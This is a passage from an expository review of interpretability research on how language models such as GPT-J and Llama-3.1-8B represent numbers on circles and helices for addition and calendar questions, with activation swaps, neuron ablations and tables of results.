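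To test the helix, they ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced that number's activation with the helix point for the right one, and measured how far the logit of the right answer rose. They compared the helix with the real activation, with the same number of principal components, with the circles alone and with a polynomial. The table gives each method's effect in its best layer as a percentage of the effect of the real activation:

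| Task | Helix | Circles alone | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the helix came closest to the real activation, and the polynomial did far worse. The circles alone did nearly as well as the helix, partly because the period-100 circle puts the numbers from 0 to 99 in order. On three other tasks, the principal components did better than the helix, so the activations probably contain further structure that those tasks use.

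Because this score tracks only the right answer's logit, an edit that raised the logits of many answers at once would also score well. A control by Kantamneni and Tegmark makes this unlikely, since a helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no causal effect. The control also shows that the formula isn't flexible enough to fit any arrangement of the numbers. Holding out some of the numbers during fitting made no meaningful difference. Removing the helix directions hurt performance about as much as removing the entire activation, which suggests that the model's addition depends on these directions.

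Kantamneni and Tegmark also propose that the models add with the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, a small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies both helices to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then form a helix for a + b, and later layers convert it into logits. In some layers, the helix for a + b fitted the last position's activations better than 27 principal components did. This is good evidence that the model computes the angle of the sum, but a Pizza network also ends up with that angle, so the fit does not distinguish between the two algorithms.

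### One adder for four tasks

Llama-3.1-8B could answer calendar questions by rotating a circular representation of weekdays, or it could convert the weekday to a number and use the circular representations it already has for sums. Feucht and colleagues tested these possibilities with questions about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, and with sums of two numbers from 1 to 100. The durations in the calendar and clock questions went up to two full cycles.

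Llama answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less (counting January as 1), but only 55 per cent of those with a larger sum. For weekdays, accuracy fell from 95 to 65 per cent once the sum passed 7. These mistakes were a first clue that the model might not be using a rotation, which would not become harder after December or Sunday because a circle has no end. However, questions that pass the end of the year or week also have longer durations on average, so the drop might partly reflect the size of the numbers.

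The researchers then used DAS to locate the calculation at the last position in the prompt. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping only the starting weekday produced the predicted answer in 98.7 per cent of test pairs, and swapping only the duration did so in 98.5 per cent. Just after the MLP, swapping the answer had a 98.3 per cent success rate. Swapping the starting month had a 93.4 per cent success rate before the MLP, but the rate was about 80 percentage points lower after it. The MLP therefore seems to combine the two inputs.

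We can't tell from these scores whether the weekday is stored on a circle, because the subspaces had eight dimensions and seven points can take any arrangement within six. Using probes, Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the answer at the last position until layers 22 to 25, several layers after swapping the answer began to work. But those probes searched only the top five principal components, so they could have missed a small circle in layer 18.

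Swaps between tasks are more convincing. The researchers combined the answer subspaces that DAS had found separately for sums and calendar questions, then copied activations between the two kinds of prompt in layer 18. An activation from 6 + 8 should change the answer to any month question to February, the fourteenth month counting from January. These swaps gave the predicted answer at least 40 per cent of the time in all three tasks. For months, they succeeded about as often as the unedited model correctly answered questions with equally large sums.

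Swapping an activation from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. Over 60 per cent of the swaps from month questions gave the predicted sum, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never represents the hundreds digit in calendar questions because those questions don't require one. If the subspace stored the month modulo 12, we would expect errors of 12 rather than 100.

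Some swaps also showed where the model goes wrong. Llama fails on "twenty months after October", but when an activation from this question is swapped into an addition question, the model can answer 30, which is 10 (for October) + 20. Swaps from month questions that Llama had answered incorrectly produced the correct sum 63 per cent of the time. In many of these cases, the model seems to have added correctly and then failed to convert the sum to a month.

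### One question under two hypotheses

The answer to "What day is six days after Friday?" is Thursday. The offset of 4 in the weekday swaps described earlier suggests that Llama represents Monday as 5 and Friday as 9. The base-10 hypothesis is that the MLP computes 9 + 6 = 15 and later layers convert 15 to Thursday. The modulo-7 hypothesis is that the MLP computes the position in the week directly, without ever representing 15.

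A second question with the same answer distinguishes the hypotheses. Two days after Tuesday is also Thursday, but the sum is 6 + 2 = 8. The table gives the derived predictions, using 8 as the number for Thursday under modulo 7.

| Edit in layer 18 | Modulo 7 | Base 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Swap "six days after Friday" into a sum | 8 | 15 |
| Swap "two days after Tuesday" into a sum | 8 | 8 |
| In the first question, turn a period-7 circle by 51.4° | Friday | Thursday |
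| In the first question, turn the circles of period 2, 5 and 10 by 180°, 72° and 36° | Thursday | Friday |

Feucht and colleagues made swaps like those in the first two rows, and the results followed the uncapped sum. They also edited the circles of period 2, 5 and 10, setting the angles to those of a chosen sum rather than turning them by a fixed amount.

Those edits worked best when the researchers counted Saturday as 0. This numbering may be the same as the one that counts Monday as 5. If Monday is 5, the following Saturday is 10, which occupies the same point as 0 on all three circles. Sunday is then 11, equivalent to 1, and the next Monday is 12, equivalent to 2.

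This account has a gap, because the numbers 6 and 16 also share a point on every one of these circles, yet 6 means Tuesday and 16 means Friday. The same problem arises for 7 and 17 and for 8 and 18. A model that used only these three circles could correctly answer at most 45 of the 49 questions with durations of up to seven days. Llama answered 45 correctly, which may be a coincidence. To avoid these errors, the model would need a larger circle or some other record of the tens digit. Feucht and colleagues acknowledge that they don't understand how Llama numbers the weekdays.

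### Neurons grouped by period

Swaps show what the MLP in layer 18 produces, and its neurons provide evidence about how. Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons whose output vectors had at least 0.4 of their length within the answer subspace for sums, a threshold they chose by eye. Only 28 neurons passed, about 0.2 per cent of the MLP. All the neurons that passed the same test for months and weekdays were among these 28, as were all but one of those for hours.

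The researchers then edited these neurons or all the others. The calendar and clock figures are for durations within one cycle:

| Task | Unedited accuracy | 28 neurons set to zero | All other neurons in the MLP set to zero | Signs of the 28 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 20.4% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 14.6% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 16.3% |
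| Sums | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 3.0% |

The 28 neurons are nearly sufficient for this layer's part in the weekday task. They are important but not strictly necessary, since accuracy after their removal stayed well above the chance level of 14 per cent. Setting them to zero also reduced accuracy from 95 to 50 per cent when a weekday question was phrased differently.

Reversing their signs did even more damage, perhaps because it shifts the circles inconsistently. Reversing a vector in a plane rotates it by a half-turn. On the period-10 circle, a half-turn adds 5 to the sum. On the period-2 circle, it switches odd and even, as adding 5 should. But adding 5 should change nothing on the period-5 circle, where a half-turn lands midway between two numbers. No single sum fits all the edited circles, so we would expect erratic answers rather than a new sum that the experimenter could predict.

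The 28 neurons fall into groups whose activity repeats every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, and each group writes to the circle with its own period. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* illustrates the result with 6 + 8:

1. On the period-2 circle, both numbers are even, so the sum is at 0.
2. On the period-5 circle, 6 is at 1 and 8 is at 3, so the sum is at 4.
3. On the period-10 circle, the sum is 14, which is also at 4.

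These positions are compatible with 4, 14, 24 and so on, and the larger circles can distinguish between them. The smaller circles may still help even though the period-10 circle already determines the other two positions, because neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the period-100 circle but directly opposite each other on the period-2 circle. To test this, Feucht and colleagues set only the two period-2 neurons to zero. Probability moved from the right month to its neighbours, as we would expect if those neurons help to separate odd from even.

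Each neuron in this MLP multiplies two quantities before it writes its output. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one quantity depended mainly on the starting hour and the other mainly on the duration. Multiplying two waves gives

cos wa cos wb = ½ cos(w(a + b)) + ½ cos(w(a − b)).

The first term on the right depends only on the sum. Adding the outputs of neurons with suitable phases could cancel the second term. This derivation shows that Llama's MLP can do the multiplication that the Clock requires, but not that the 28 neurons do it this way. For ordinary sums, both quantities in every neuron depended on both numbers.

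Feucht and colleagues tested the circles directly by fitting probes for each period on ordinary sums alone, then using them to set the angles in calendar questions. Averaged over prompts, the predicted day, month or hour became likely. The evidence is weaker than the averages suggest because the activations were enlarged tenfold, as mentioned earlier, and the results varied between prompts. Steering largely failed on "three months after January" but worked for most targets on "seven months after January". Goodfire accordingly describes the account as "compelling, but incomplete". The swaps and neuron ablations are better evidence for the shared adder because they did not require enlarged activations.

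### How a weekday circle can feed a base-10 sum

The base-10 mechanism is compatible with the success of the earlier circle edits. Suppose an experimenter asks which day is six days after Monday and moves the starting day's activation to Friday's point on the circle. If later layers add in base 10, the starting number changes from 5 to 9 and the sum from 11 to 15, so the answer changes from Sunday to Thursday. Rotating six steps around the weekday circle would produce the same change. The two mechanisms also agree for every other choice of day and duration.

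A circle of inputs therefore does not determine the modulus used in the computation. The circle only has to keep the seven days distinct, so that later layers can convert each one to a number. Karkada and colleagues showed that word statistics are enough to produce such a circle. In Llama-3.1-8B, the weekday circle appears at the starting day's word and again near the output, with base-10 circles between them. Converting the day to the nearest of seven numbers might also explain the abrupt changes that Gupta and colleagues saw when they moved Llama's activation between two days in an early layer.

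The reconciliation relies on results from different models, since Engels and colleagues edited Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, while Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama-3.1-8B. Mistral could still compute weekdays by rotating directly around its weekday circle. Inserting its activations from weekday questions into sums would test this, because adding modulo 7 does not require distinguishing 15 from 8.

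### Edits at different depths

All these experiments depend on editing the right position in the right layer. In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) varied the position and the layer in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using questions about months, weekdays and a 12-hour clock.

The researchers averaged the activations for each starting month and added the difference between two averages to the activation at the month's word. They did the same for durations, and for the predicted answer at the last position. They scored each edit by how far it shifted the logits from the old answer towards the new one.

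| Edit | Early layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Add a difference at the month or the duration | Large effect | Little effect |
| Add a difference at the last position | Little effect | Large effect |
| Change only the direction at the month or the duration | Almost none | Almost none |
| Change only the direction at the last position | Little effect | Large effect |
| Change only the length, at any of these positions | Almost none | Almost none |

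The change was sharp and occurred about two-thirds of the way through each model. By the late layers, information about the starting month has already moved elsewhere, so a failed edit to the month there is poor evidence that the model ignores it. The change also helps explain the contrast described earlier between edits to Llama's weekday ring at layer 2, before the change, and at layer 28, after it.

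"Direction" and "length" here refer to the whole activation, which has thousands of dimensions, not to the angle and radius in a plane. The failure of the length edits therefore does not show that a circle's radius is unimportant, because a point can move to the centre of a small circle with hardly any change in the length of the full activation.

Haim and McNamee conclude that direction controls the prediction only in the late layers. The late-layer result is convincing because the direction edits worked at the last position and the length edits did not. I am more cautious about the early layers. Adding a difference, as in the first row of the table, changes both direction and length. Since changing the length alone did almost nothing, the effect must have involved the direction.

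One possible explanation is that the direction-only edit replaced the activation's entire direction with the average for the target month, which would also have erased anything else stored there. But Engels and colleagues also replaced most of the activation with an average, and their edit worked well in early layers. The two results are hard to reconcile without a direct comparison on the same prompts.

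### Counting characters in a line

A language model can also rotate its own representation of a quantity, without any intervention. In Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model must track how many characters it has used and compare this with the line width. They found that it represents the character count along a curve in a low-dimensional subspace. Attention heads then twist this curve relative to a similar one for line width, which lets the model estimate how much space remains.

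A simplified derivation on a circle shows how the twist can help. Suppose the count c is at angle ωc and the line width w is at angle ωw. If an attention head turns the count forwards by ωd before comparing the two, their similarity is

cos(ω(c + d − w)).

This is largest when w − c = d, so the head responds most strongly when d characters remain. Heads with different values of d can together give a finer estimate than any one head.

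The researchers checked their account by intervening on these representations, and also found character sequences that disrupted the count. Unlike weekdays, the number of characters in a line doesn't return to its starting value after a fixed cycle, and its curve need not close. A full turn therefore has no natural meaning here, and an experimenter who wanted to change the count would do better to move the activation along the curve.
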